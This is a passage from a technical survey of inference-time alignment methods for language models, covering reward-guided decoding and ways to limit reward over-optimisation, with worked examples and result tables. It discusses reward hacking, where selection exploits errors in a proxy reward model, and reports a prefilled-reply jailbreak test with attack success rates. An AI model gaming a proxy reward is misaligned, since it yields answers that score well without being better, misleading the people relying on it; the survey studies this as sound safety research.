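With the same Mistral model, CARDS raised the proxy reward much more than it raised quality as judged by GPT-4. Unguided answers had an average reward of 5.05 and a GPT-4 score of 7.05 out of 10. Best-of-N reached 7.61 and 7.45, and CARDS reached 12.49 and 7.65. The GPT-4 score rose by 0.16 points per point of reward between unguided answers and best-of-N, but by 0.04 between best-of-N and CARDS. Quality did not fall, so this was not over-optimisation, but most of the extra reward brought little improvement that GPT-4 could detect. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the reward model's accuracy and is open to reward hacking, particularly on text unlike the training data.

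### Using the reward model's gradient

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, also act only at uncertain points, but they do not rely on the base model to propose every token. Their method, GGRO, uses the reward model's gradient, which estimates how the score would change if a different token stood at a given position. When the entropy passes a threshold, GGRO inserts the token that the gradient favours most, called a nudging token, and lets the base model continue to the next uncertain point. It repeats this a few times from the same place and keeps the segment with the highest reward. (The printed formula has a sign that would favour the token that lowers the reward most, contrary to the description in words.)

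GGRO's largest gains came in a safety test in which an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply to a harmful request. With Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded 54.0% of the time without guidance, 34.3% with best-of-64, 35.6% with CARDS and 26.2% with GGRO. Much of GGRO's improvement came from the gradient, since the attack succeeded 38% of the time when the base model proposed segments at the same uncertain points without it. GGRO also refused 3.6% of harmless requests, compared with 0.4% for best-of-64.

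Lin and Zhang varied the entropy threshold on 100 of the harmful requests, which shows how the guidance interval affects the result.

| Entropy threshold | Share of tokens that are nudging tokens | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.2% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 13.8% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 9.7% | 26% |
| 2.0 | 6.3% | 38% |
| 2.5 | 3.1% | 38% |

Reducing the share of nudging tokens from 16% to 10% made almost no difference, but reducing it to 6% removed much of the protection. This supports the idea that a minority of positions matter most. The test used only 100 requests, so the exact threshold is uncertain, and the best value may differ for other tasks.

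Intervening less often also saves time on long answers. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions that call for long reasoning, 100 answers took 367 minutes with GGRO, 528 with CARDS and 1,293 with best-of-64. On a dialogue task with short answers, GGRO took 252 minutes, longer than CARDS at 92 or best-of-64 at 201.

Lin and Zhang tested for over-optimisation on MMLU-Pro by giving GGRO and best-of-N more computing time. As best-of-N went up to 48 candidates, its accuracy rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. GGRO's accuracy kept improving with up to 8 attempts per segment, and its reward rose moderately and then levelled off. They suggest that GGRO is safer because it chooses among few candidates at a time and so meets fewer extreme errors. But since its reward levelled off, GGRO may have optimised less in the range they tested. A comparison at equal reward would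 help distinguish the two explanations.

Using few candidates protects less against over-optimisation when the gradient proposes the tokens. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of any answer by at most N, whereas GGRO can insert a token that the base model would almost never choose. If it always inserted a token with a base probability of 1 in 1,000, that step would add 6.9 nats, more than eight choices among five candidates would add. The gradient also comes from the reward model, so it can point towards text that the reward model scores too highly as well as better text.

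## Rewards for finished answers applied to unfinished text

Methods that use the reward model during generation have to score a prefix, the part of an answer written so far. But most reward models learn only from comparisons of finished answers. A prefix's score should be its value, a kind of average of the rewards of the finished answers it can still lead to.

### The tilted distribution, one token at a time

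The tilted distribution multiplies the probability of each finished answer by exp(β × reward). To find its rule for the next token, let W(h) be the average of exp(β r(y)) over the answers y that the base model would write if it continued from prefix h. Adding up all the answers that begin with h shows that the tilted distribution gives them a total probability of p(h) × W(h) / Z. Dividing the total for h followed by token a by the total for h alone gives

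q(a | h) = p(a | h) × W(h + a) / W(h)

The soft value of a prefix, V(h) = (1/β) log W(h), puts this on the same scale as the reward:

q(a | h) = p(a | h) × exp(β [V(h + a) − V(h)])

Deng and Raffel's token rule has the same form, but uses a learned prefix reward instead of the soft value. For a finished answer, V is the reward. For a prefix, W(h) is the average of W(h + a) over the base model's next tokens, so in principle one could compute every value by working backwards from the end. *PITA* (2025) uses this recursion to prove that the soft-value rule is optimal under the KL penalty. In practice there are too many continuations to compute every value this way, and, as *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, rewards for finished answers do not supply the value at every prefix.

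When β is small, the soft value is close to the average final reward plus β/2 times the reward's variance. As β grows, it approaches the reward of the best answer the base model could still write. If answers are either right or wrong, with rewards of 1 and 0, then W(h) = 1 + s(e^β − 1), where s is the chance that the base model finishes correctly from h. Ranking prefixes by s then gives the same order as ranking them by soft value. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the score of a reasoning step as this chance.

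### A two-step example

Suppose the base model is equally likely to start an answer with opening A or opening B. After A, the finished answer has a reward of 6 half the time and −6 half the time. After B, the reward is always 4. These rewards come from an example in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

| β | Soft value of A | Soft value of B | Tilted probability of A |
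|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.70 | 4 | 44% |
| 1 | 5.31 | 4 | 79% |
| 3 | 5.77 | 4 | 99.5% |
| Infinity | 6 | 4 | 100% |

Now suppose a reward model scores all three finished answers correctly but, given the openings alone, scores A at 1 and B at 2. A greedy method therefore starts with B and ends with an answer worth 4, although one worth 6 was available. A method that samples at β = 1 starts with A only 27% of the time. Even if it then chooses the ending correctly, its average reward is 4.5, compared with 5.6 for the tilted distribution.

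The right score for a prefix depends on how the system will write the remaining text. Opening A is better only if guidance continues. If the base model writes the rest unaided, A leads to an average reward of 0, and B is better. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives the plain average reward as the best prefix score for a search that commits to one prefix and returns a single completion drawn from it.

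### What training on finished answers leaves open

*A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained only on finished answers can give prefixes arbitrary scores. The paper writes an answer's reward as the sum of its tokens' rewards. Training constrains only the total, and many sets of token rewards have the same total. For example, every token could have a reward of 0 except the last, which carries the whole reward. A token-level method using this model would behave like the unguided base model until the final token. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) makes the same point about final verdicts in general, arguing that a model can divide a verdict among tokens only by adding structure from data or prior knowledge.

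The theorem shows that training does not guarantee useful prefix scores, but a real reward model's scores may still be useful. The model applies the same weights to finished and unfinished text, so some of what it learns may carry over.

Rashid's team tested this with 40 pairs of summaries, about ten for each length. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair, and the team compared their choices with the reward model's. The choices matched 80% of the time for complete summaries, but only 50%, 43% and 50% of the time for summaries cut to 25%, 50% and 75% of their length. The exact figures are unreliable because there were so few pairs.

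*From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a larger test on pairs of dialogue replies. Whole-answer reward models scored the beginning of the preferred reply higher in 57% of pairs after 5 tokens and 60% after 50. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because the first five tokens often do not reveal which reply will be better.

Xie and colleagues set a target of 100%, which they call score consistency. It requires that if one answer scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes must score at least as high as the other's corresponding prefix. This is too strict to be useful. In the two-step example, the answer worth 6 scores higher than the one worth 4, so A must score at least as high as B. But the answer worth 4 scores higher than the one worth −6, so B must also score at least as high as A. A and B must therefore have equal scores,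 which give no guidance on the first choice.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports more favourable evidence. On 50 dialogue prompts, an ordinary reward model's scores for partial answers correlated more strongly with its scores for the finished answers as the text grew. However, a correlation across prompts can arise because some prompts receive higher scores than others, and such differences do not help in choosing between continuations of the same prompt.

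### Training on partial answers

In 2024, Rashid's team proposed fixing this by training the reward model on prefixes too. Their method, PARGS, cuts both answers in a training pair to the same length i and assumes that the preferred answer also has the better beginning. It then applies the usual comparison loss to the two beginnings.

The paper argues that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, σ(r(h₁) − r(h₂)) becomes the chance that an answer starting with h₁ is preferred to one starting with h₂. This chance depends on how the answers in the training data continue. In the two-step example, if the training answers continue as the base model's do, people whose preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model would prefer an answer starting with A 44% of the time. PARGS would therefore learn to score B higher, whatever the value of β.

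The argument also has a gap, because a single score per prefix cannot always reproduce these chances. If another opening, C, always leads to an answer worth 0, answers starting with B beat those starting with C 98% of the time. Any scores that matched both this figure and the 44% for A against B would imply that A beats C 98% of the time, but the true figure is 50%.

Rashid (2026), in *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*, tested the assumption that the label of a whole answer also applies to its prefixes. He cut rejected summaries to 25% or 50% of their length and had the base model complete each one three times. The preferred summary scored higher than all three completions in 62% and 60% of cases, respectively. In the other cases, at least one completion scored as high or higher, even though training would label its beginning as worse. The test compared these completions with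 whole preferred summaries, so it did not separately measure the quality of the preferred summaries' beginnings.

PARGS does not sample from a single tilted distribution over finished answers. Let q_i be the tilted distribution over prefixes of length i, with the learned prefix score as its reward. PARGS chooses the next token with probability proportional to

q_i(h + a) / q_(i−1)(h)

If q_i and q_(i−1) described prefixes of finished answers drawn from the same distribution, this ratio would be that distribution's exact next-token probability. Scores learned from prefix comparisons generally don't meet this condition. Exact soft values would, but they are infeasible to compute, so Rashid and colleagues present the ratio as a necessary compromise.

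The comparison of PARGS with other methods used GPT-2 Large as the base model for summaries, Llama-2-7B for dialogue and Zephyr-7B for prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. A separate reward model for whole answers scored 100 outputs for each task.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
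| ARGS (whole-answer reward) | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

PARGS clearly beat ARGS on summaries, and GPT-4 preferred the PARGS summary 73% of the time. Part of this gain came from sampling, since ARGS is greedy here and a greedy version of PARGS scored 2.06. On dialogue, the greedy version scored the same as ARGS, and PARGS significantly beat only unguided text. Best-of-10, which scores only finished answers, did much better than PARGS on dialogue and UltraFeedback.

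However, PARGS needed less computation than best-of-10. Scoring ten candidate tokens at every step added 4.3 times the base model's computation for GPT-2 Large and 0.47 times for the much larger Llama model, whereas best-of-10 adds 9 times. In a separate test on summaries with ten candidates per token, strengthening the guidance from β = 1 to β = 2 raised average reward from 3.35 to 3.88, but at β = 2.5 it fell to 2.65.

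### Values, single-call rewards and process rewards

Later repairs differ mainly in what they train the prefix score to predict.

| Method | Training signal | What the score estimates | Reward-model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled Decoding | Rewards of answers completed by the base model | Average final reward | One per candidate |
| PARGS | Beginnings of preferred and rejected answers | How often answers with this beginning win | One per candidate |
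| FaRMA | Comparisons of finished answers, and agreement with the best next token | Reward of the best possible ending | One for all next tokens |
| SP-PRM | Prefix pairs on which a reference reward model agrees with the label | A mixture of likely success and apparent quality so far | One per candidate |

Controlled Decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, learns a value function from the base model's own completions, so developers must retrain it for each new base model. In the two-step example, it gives A a value of 0 and B a value of 4. The exact soft value also depends on the base model, because an excellent ending is of little use if the base model almost never writes it. The 2025 paper by Rashid and colleagues treats Controlled Decoding's dependence on the base model as a flaw, but for guided sampling the flaw is that a plain average ignores the variance in reward, which matters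 more as β increases.

Value functions also contain sampling error. If a prefix has a 50% chance of success, an estimate from eight completions has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trains a reward model to predict the expected final reward at every token, so it doesn't need a separate value model. The resulting model could serve as the value function in reinforcement learning without further training.

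FaRMA, the single-call method from the 2025 paper, changes both the design and the target. Its reward model outputs a score for every possible next token at once, just as a language model does. Training alternates between ordinary comparisons of finished answers and a second loss,

½ [V(h) − maxₐ V(h + a)]²

which makes the score of each prefix match the score of its best extension. If training succeeds perfectly, every prefix has the reward of its best possible ending, so A scores 6 and B scores 4. This is the soft value at infinite β, provided that the base model can write every ending. At any finite β it overstates the value of prefixes whose good endings are rare. Taking the maximum of many estimated values can also introduce a winner's curse into training.

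The paper's experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for summaries and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model for dialogue. A separate reward model again scored the results. CARDS, described earlier, scores segments that end at uncertain points.

| Method | Summaries, reward | Summaries, minutes | Dialogue, reward | Dialogue, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
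| Controlled Decoding | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 31 | 1.63 | 31 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 17 | 1.92 | 20 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |

FaRMA was much faster than ARGS because it made about 53 reward-model calls per summary instead of 597. The differences in reward are less certain, with standard errors of 0.12 to 0.19. On UltraFeedback, PARGS scored slightly higher than FaRMA (−1.01 against −1.20) but took 50 minutes instead of 11. Training FaRMA for summaries took 82 minutes, about a third of the time needed to retrain the base model by reinforcement learning. Rashid later tested FaRMA on mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69% on GSM8K and from 29% to 43% on MATH-500, though he did not compare these results with best-of-N.

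SP-PRM, the method of Xie and colleagues, turns a whole-answer reward model into a process reward model without new human labels. It works as follows:

1. Cut each pair of answers at several random lengths.
2. Score the two prefixes with a larger whole-answer reward model, used as a reference.
3. Discard the pair if the reference prefers the beginning of the rejected answer.
4. Train on the remaining pairs, giving more weight to those with a wide gap between the reference scores.

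The weight is 1 divided by the entropy of the reference model's implied preference, so a gap of 1 point gives a weight of 1.7 and a gap of 3 points gives 5.2. The filter relies on the kind of score that Rashid's theorem calls into question. Xie and colleagues justify this by reporting that models that produce such scores agreed with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 on more than 65% of prefix pairs.

The table gives their accuracy on GSM8K with two Llama models. Without guidance, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 54.0% and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 61.5%.

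| Selection | 1B, whole-answer reward | 1B, SP-PRM | 3B, whole-answer reward | 3B, SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token (ARGS) | 45.5% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 61.0% |
| Beam search over chunks | 57.5% | 61.0% | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Best-of-8 | 50.5% | 61.0% | 62.0% | 68.0% |
| Best-of-16 | 63.5% | 65.5% | 70.5% | 72.5% |

Guiding every token with a whole-answer reward made both models less accurate than no guidance. SP-PRM recovered most of the lost accuracy but was no more accurate than unguided text. It also improved best-of-N, which never scores a prefix, so better prefix scores cannot be the only reason it helped. The extra training may have produced a better reward model for finished answers. After training, even the largest model scored the beginning of the preferred reply higher only about 65% of the time at 50 tokens.

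One of the team's tests conflicts with the results for PARGS. When they removed the reference model and trained on all the prefix pairs, the loss was essentially the same as PARGS's. On dialogue with the 3-billion-parameter model, ARGS then won or tied against unguided text 46% of the time, down from 56% with the original whole-answer reward. Some of the output was repetitive and incoherent. Training on prefixes therefore does not reliably fix the problem by itself, and its effect may depend on the data, the reward model and the decoding method.

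### How accurate intermediate scores must be

Zhu and Lu (2026) study how errors in prefix scores affect guided sampling in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*. Let Ŵ(h) be an estimate of W(h) that is exact for finished answers. If the estimates were perfect, Ŵ(h) would equal the base model's average of Ŵ one step later. The Bellman error ε is the smallest number for which these two quantities never differ by more than a factor of 1 + ε.

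If a sampler follows the token rule with Ŵ in place of W, the product of its token probabilities gives each finished answer its correct tilted weight times one error factor for every intermediate prefix. Over T steps, these factors can multiply to (1 + ε)^(T−1). For 100 steps, this is 1.10 at ε = 0.001, 2.7 at ε = 0.01 and about 12,500 at ε = 0.1. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, but they are not guaranteed to.

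Zhu and Lu prove that after t steps the sampler's total variation distance from its target is at most 2tε. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it cannot exceed 1. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.2, ε must be at most 0.001 for an answer of 100 tokens, or 0.02 for an answer of five sentences with one choice per sentence. With ε at 0.001, the soft value can be inconsistent by at most about 0.001 reward points per step at β = 1, and by a fifth of that at β = 5. The same guarantee therefore requires more accurate prefix scores when guidance is stricter or more frequent.

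Extra computation can compensate for some error. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps N unfinished answers and repeats these steps:

1. Extend each one by a step, using the base model.
2. Give each a weight equal to its new Ŵ divided by its old Ŵ.
3. Draw N unfinished answers from the pool, with probability proportional to their weights.

An overrated prefix gains copies at first but loses them later when its score falls, if better prefixes have survived. Zhu and Lu prove that if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T, the total work needed for a given accuracy grows only polynomially with T. They also prove that if ε is fixed, any method that samples from the base model and uses prefix scores can need work that grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3). At T = 100, this factor is 1.9 for ε = 0.01, 575 for ε = 0.1 and about 10²⁰ for ε = 1.

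These results describe worst-case growth, not practical settings. For five sentences, with ε = 0.1 and scores that at most double or halve at each step, the paper's formula requires about 16,000 unfinished answers to guarantee a distance of 0.1. Real methods have improved answers with far fewer candidates and with scores that rank only about 60% of prefixes correctly. Improving on the base model is much easier than matching the tilted distribution closely. But inaccurate scores can still cause a method to discard a prefix that leads to the best answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* notes that discarding prefixes based on learned scores is generally unsafe.

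Accurate prefix scores also don't correct errors in the reward for finished answers. Suppose the answer with a reward of 6 in the two-step example has a true reward of −2. At β = 1, guidance with exact soft values produces that answer 79% of the time, and the average true reward is −0.7. Guidance with the inaccurate prefix scores of 1 and 2 produces it only 27% of the time, and the average true reward is 2.4.

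## Correcting the scores to limit over-optimisation

Several methods aim to limit the harm from errors in the reward for finished answers while keeping the benefit of a large pool. They either lower scores that are likely to be too high or choose less strictly among the top scores. Most subtract a penalty from the reward. Here λ is the penalty's weight, which many papers call β.

### Penalising unlikely or unusual answers

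*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduced two such penalties. The likelihood version picks the candidate with the highest value of

r(y) + λ log p(y)

so an answer loses reward if the base model seldom writes it. This is the highest-score form of Wang and colleagues' tempered and tilted rule, with λ = (α − 1)/β. It costs almost nothing, because the base model computes p(y) while writing the answer.

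The similarity version picks the candidate with the highest value of

r(y) − λ × (average distance from y to the candidates in the pool)

An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and the distance between two answers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If λ is very large, the reward no longer matters and the rule returns the most typical candidate, as an older method called minimum Bayes risk decoding does. The rule compares every pair of candidates, so it makes 8,128 comparisons for N = 128 and 130,816 for N = 512. Comparing two vectors takes far less computation than writing an answer, so this growth matters mainly for very large pools, although *From Curiosity to Caution* calls it impractical even for moderate N.

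Ichihara and colleagues explain what each penalty assumes about the reward model's errors. They treat selection as a game against an adversary who may lower the rewards within limits. Under the KL penalty, the adversary can lower a single answer's reward by at most λ log(1/p(y)), which equals the likelihood penalty. This version therefore assumes that rarer answers may be more overrated. The similarity version assumes that similar answers have similar errors, differing by at most λ times the distance between the answers. They did not check whether real errors stay within either limit.

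They compared both versions with ordinary best-of-128, using answers from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They chose λ on separate prompts and used another reward model as the judge. In the table, 50% means no difference from best-of-128. The second column shows how closely the proxy's ranking of answers matched the judge's.

| Proxy reward model and prompts | Rank correlation with the judge | Likelihood version | Similarity version | Length rule |
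|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large, harmlessness | 0.09 | 46.9% | 62.2% | 54.8% |
| SHP-XL, harmlessness | 0.14 | 40.4% | 57.1% | 54.2% |
| SHP-Large, helpfulness | 0.38 | 19.9% | 52.4% | 49.9% |
| OASST, helpfulness | 0.39 | 44.9% | 52.5% | 52.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, helpfulness | 0.75 | 50.0% | 49.9% | 50.2% |

The similarity version helped most when the proxy was nearly useless. With SHP-Large on harmlessness, even a randomly chosen candidate beat the best-of-128 choice 52.7% of the time, and the most typical candidate, chosen without any reward, did so 57.4% of the time. With the most accurate proxy, the penalty made no difference.

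The likelihood version did not beat best-of-N in any of the 15 combinations of proxy and prompts, and the best λ was always the smallest tested. One reason is that long answers have much lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the log-probability is −14 for 20 tokens and −139 for 200, so the penalty mostly favours short answers. Ichihara and colleagues therefore also tried subtracting λ divided by the answer's length, which penalises short answers instead. This length rule scored between 49.9% and 54.8% and needs no extra model. Its gains could be partly due to the judge, itself a reward model, scoring longer answers higher.

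### Coverage and pessimistic rejection sampling

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* asks how well any selection method can do when the reward model has a given root-mean-square error, ε. The answer depends on coverage, which measures how often the base model writes the kind of answer one wants. For a target distribution q*, the coverage coefficient is

C(q*) = the average, over answers y drawn from q*, of q*(y) / p(y)

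Suppose 5% of the base model's answers are right, and the target is the base model restricted to those answers. This ratio is then 20 for every right answer, so C is 20. A lower C means better coverage.

Coverage matters because ε describes errors on the base model's ordinary answers, while selection returns different ones. For any distribution q, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average size of the error under q ≤ ε × √C(q)

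For best-of-N without ties, C is N²/(2N − 1), or roughly N/2. With ε = 0.1, the limit on the winner's average error therefore rises from 0.15 at N = 4 to 0.71 at N = 100. The paper also constructs cases in which best-of-N's regret (its shortfall in true reward) grows about as fast as the earlier ε√N limit.

If N is small, the pool may contain no good answer. Best-of-N has only N to adjust, both for finding good answers and for limiting over-optimisation. Even with the ideal N, its guaranteed bound on regret shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's error, while the best possible bound shrinks in proportion to ε. Making the error 1,000 times smaller would tighten the Best-of-N bound 100-fold and the best possible bound 1,000-fold.

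The paper's alternative, inference-time pessimism, penalises the coverage coefficient directly. It aims for the distribution q that maximises the average proxy reward minus (λ/2) × (C(q) − 1). The solution is

q(y) = p(y) × max(0, r(y) − t) / λ

where the cut-off t makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method approximates it as follows:

1. Draw N answers from the base model and score them.
2. Find the t at which the average of max(0, r(y) − t) over the pool equals λ.
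3. Go through the answers in turn. Reject any that score below t, and accept each of the others with probability (r(y) − t) / (R − t), where R is the highest possible reward.
4. Return the first accepted answer, or one more ordinary draw if none passes.

The earlier pool has four candidates with proxy rewards of 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.2, and the last has a true reward of only 0.1. At λ = 0.5, the cut-off t is 0.23 and the candidates' shares are 0%, 13%, 38% and 48%. The average true reward is 0.50, compared with 0.45 for soft selection at its best β. The cut-off removes the worst candidate, and the weights above it increase linearly with proxy reward instead of exponentially.

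This slower growth also reduces the computation needed. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the rule multiplies an answer's probability by at most 11. A KL penalty with the same weight (β = 10) can multiply it by up to about 22,000, so rejection sampling needs correspondingly more draws.

Once N is larger than roughly R/λ, the regret is at most of order

ε√C + λC + ε²/λ

where C is the target's coverage coefficient. This limit does not depend on N. The best λ is about ε/√C, which gives a regret of order ε√C, and the paper proves that no method can guarantee a better order than this. With C = 20 and ε = 0.1, that λ is 0.022 and the pool needs about 45 candidates, ignoring constants and logarithms. Quality can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it cannot fall below that level. In practice, developers know neither ε nor C and have to tune λ.

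The experiments used up to 8,192 candidates per problem. The table shows the relative change in Mistral-7B's accuracy compared with single answers, with the smallest reward model first.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% | +47.5% | +46.2% |
| Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% | +133.1% | +129.6% |
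| ArmoRM | +63.7% | +53.2% | +102.1% | +91.4% |

Pessimism turned a loss into a gain with the weakest reward model but lowered the result by about 10 points with ArmoRM. The comparison also gave pessimism an advantage, because the team tuned λ but kept N fixed for best-of-N. When N was also tuned, the two methods performed about equally.

The paper's explanation is that answers to these tasks are either right or wrong, so the ratio q*(y)/p(y) is the same for every right answer. The theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is already close to optimal in that case. Pessimism should have an advantage when a few answers have a far higher ratio than the rest. Suppose the target returns one answer 99.9% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, and the base model returns them with probabilities of one half and one in a million. The average ratio over the target's answers is about 3, but the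 highest is 1,000. The paper predicts such gaps when graders judge whole proofs, but did not test this.

### Detecting unfamiliar answers

Inference-time pessimism looks only at the scores, so it treats two answers with the same score alike even if one is ordinary and the other garbled. *From Curiosity to Caution* objects that this is too conservative, because guarding against every possible error also holds back unusual answers that really are better. Its own method, caution, estimates how unfamiliar each answer is:

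1. Have the base model answer a set of training prompts. The answers need no labels.
2. Run them through the frozen reward model and record the output of an early layer.
3. Train a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce that output.
4. For each new answer, measure the squared difference between the layer's output and the predictor's. A large difference suggests that the answer is unlike the training answers.
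5. Return the candidate with the highest reward minus λ times this difference.

The method reverses a reinforcement learning technique that encourages exploration by rewarding an agent for reaching situations its predictor gets wrong. Measuring the predictor's error takes about as much compute as calculating the reward, and the predictor needs training only once. The method relies on the assumption that overrated answers are usually unfamiliar and good ones usually are not.

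In the tests, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated up to 512 answers per problem, and OASST scored them. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K problems. BigBench-Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, many of which are not mathematical.

| Selection rule | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, peak | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
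| Reward only | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution raised peak accuracy by 3.3 points and accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 points. The paper describes accuracy with caution as rising steadily with N, but the table shows a fall of 1.5 points from the peak.

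On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward gave the best results. Caution's gains there were measured with OASST, a reward model that gave worse results at large N than using no reward. Best-of-N also lost accuracy with OASST in the tests of inference-time pessimism. The main experiments do not show whether caution would improve on a strong reward model. They also do not compare caution directly with inference-time pessimism, so the objection that pessimism is too conservative rests on the earlier paper's results.

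Some of the gain may come from formatting. The prompts required the final number to follow a special marker, but the reward model often gave higher scores to long answers that left out the marker. According to the paper, most answers to easy problems contain the right result but not all follow the format, and the penalty filters out those that don't. A simple format check might produce some of the same improvement, but the main comparisons do not include one.

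The correction also depends on the choice of layer and predictor. The best accuracy at N = 512 was 81.0% when the predictor learned to reproduce a layer of the reward model, but 74.9% when it learned to reproduce a randomly initialised network. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's layer more accurately but selected slightly worse answers, apparently because they also reproduced it well on unfamiliar text.

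The paper's theorem covers a simplified case in which answers are normally distributed vectors, true quality depends on some directions and the reward model's errors lie in the others. Best-of-N then falls short of perfect selection by a fixed fraction, while the cautious method's fractional shortfall shrinks to zero as N grows. If the errors are independent of quality, however, best-of-N also keeps improving as N grows, as in the earlier example with normal errors. The theorem therefore shows that caution can make better use of the candidates, but it does not show that caution prevents quality from declining.

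### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block question the measure of success rather than the scores. (Block also co-wrote the pessimism and caution papers.) They measure a method by its win rate, the chance that its answer is truly better than an ordinary answer from the base model, with ties counting as half. They measure the reward model's error as the chance δ that it ranks two ordinary answers wrongly.

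They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor under these measures. The result differs for average reward because the examples where best-of-N does poorly rely on rare answers with extreme values, which hardly affect the win rate.

Best-of-N still suffers when N is too large. Part of the limit on its shortfall is of order

N × δ × log(1/δ)

For a reward model that ranks 75% of pairs correctly, δ × log(1/δ) is about 0.35. If we ignore the unknown constant, the limit exceeds 1 at N = 3. It then guarantees nothing, because a win rate cannot fall short by more than 1. The theorem helps explain why best-of-N is hard to beat, but it does not give a safe N for reward models of ordinary accuracy.

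To stop the decline, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N candidates and returning one at random from the top N/M by proxy reward. With M = 16 and N = 1,600, the rule picks from the top 100. M determines how strict the selection is, and a larger N only makes it more precise. The rule needs no extra model or uncertainty estimate. Its shortfall is at most of order Mδ + 1/N, plus a term for the part of the target's probability that exceeds M times the base model's.

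The paper says that this variant provably eliminates reward hacking, but the guarantee applies only to N, so a developer still has to tune M. The earlier reward model, which ranks answers perfectly except that its top 5% are worthless, shows why. With M = 4 and a very large pool, average quality is 0.68, better than the 0.62 of best-of-4, and it stays there however large N becomes. With M = 20, every selected answer comes from the worthless 5%, so average quality is 0 and the win rate is 2.5%.

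Sriraman and Block also prove that inference-time pessimism can do arbitrarily worse than their variant on win rate. They ran no experiments. Their results extend to comparisons with another model, such as a strong rival, but only if that model is at most L times as likely as the base model to give any particular answer. The limits then grow in proportion to L, which could be enormous for a rival that writes very differently from the base model.

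Win rate suits chat assistants and writing tools, where people compare two answers and quality has no natural unit. Average reward is better when the size of a loss matters, as with medical advice, financial decisions or robots working near people. For tasks with only right and wrong answers, the choice hardly matters, because the win rate is one half plus half the gain in accuracy. For example, raising accuracy from 40% to 60% gives a win rate of 60%.

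### Reward-model ensembles

An older approach is to score each answer with several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways to combine the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and lowering the average when the models disagree. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the last two methods showed no over-optimisation, but averaging did when 25% of the training labels were wrong.

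These rules work when the errors differ between models. If three models score a mediocre answer at 3.0, 0.9 and 1.1, taking the lowest score removes the overestimate. If they score it at 3.0, 3.1 and 2.9, neither taking the lowest score nor penalising disagreement helps much. Models trained on the same comparisons can easily share a fault, such as a preference for long answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* cites a 2023 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

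An ensemble of k full models takes about k times as much compute to train and to score with as a single model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this compute by using one shared network with three small output layers, each giving its own score. In reinforcement learning with a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, this design led to a similar true reward to using three separate reward models. The experiment did not test best-of-N. Sharing most of the network may also make the scores more likely to contain the same errors.

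### Hotter and more varied pools

The tests of regularised best-of-N, inference-time pessimism and caution used only a sampling temperature of τ = 1. Ichihara and colleagues also removed the least likely tokens with nucleus sampling. The ensemble paper reports results for different combining rules, model sizes and amounts of data, but not for different temperatures.

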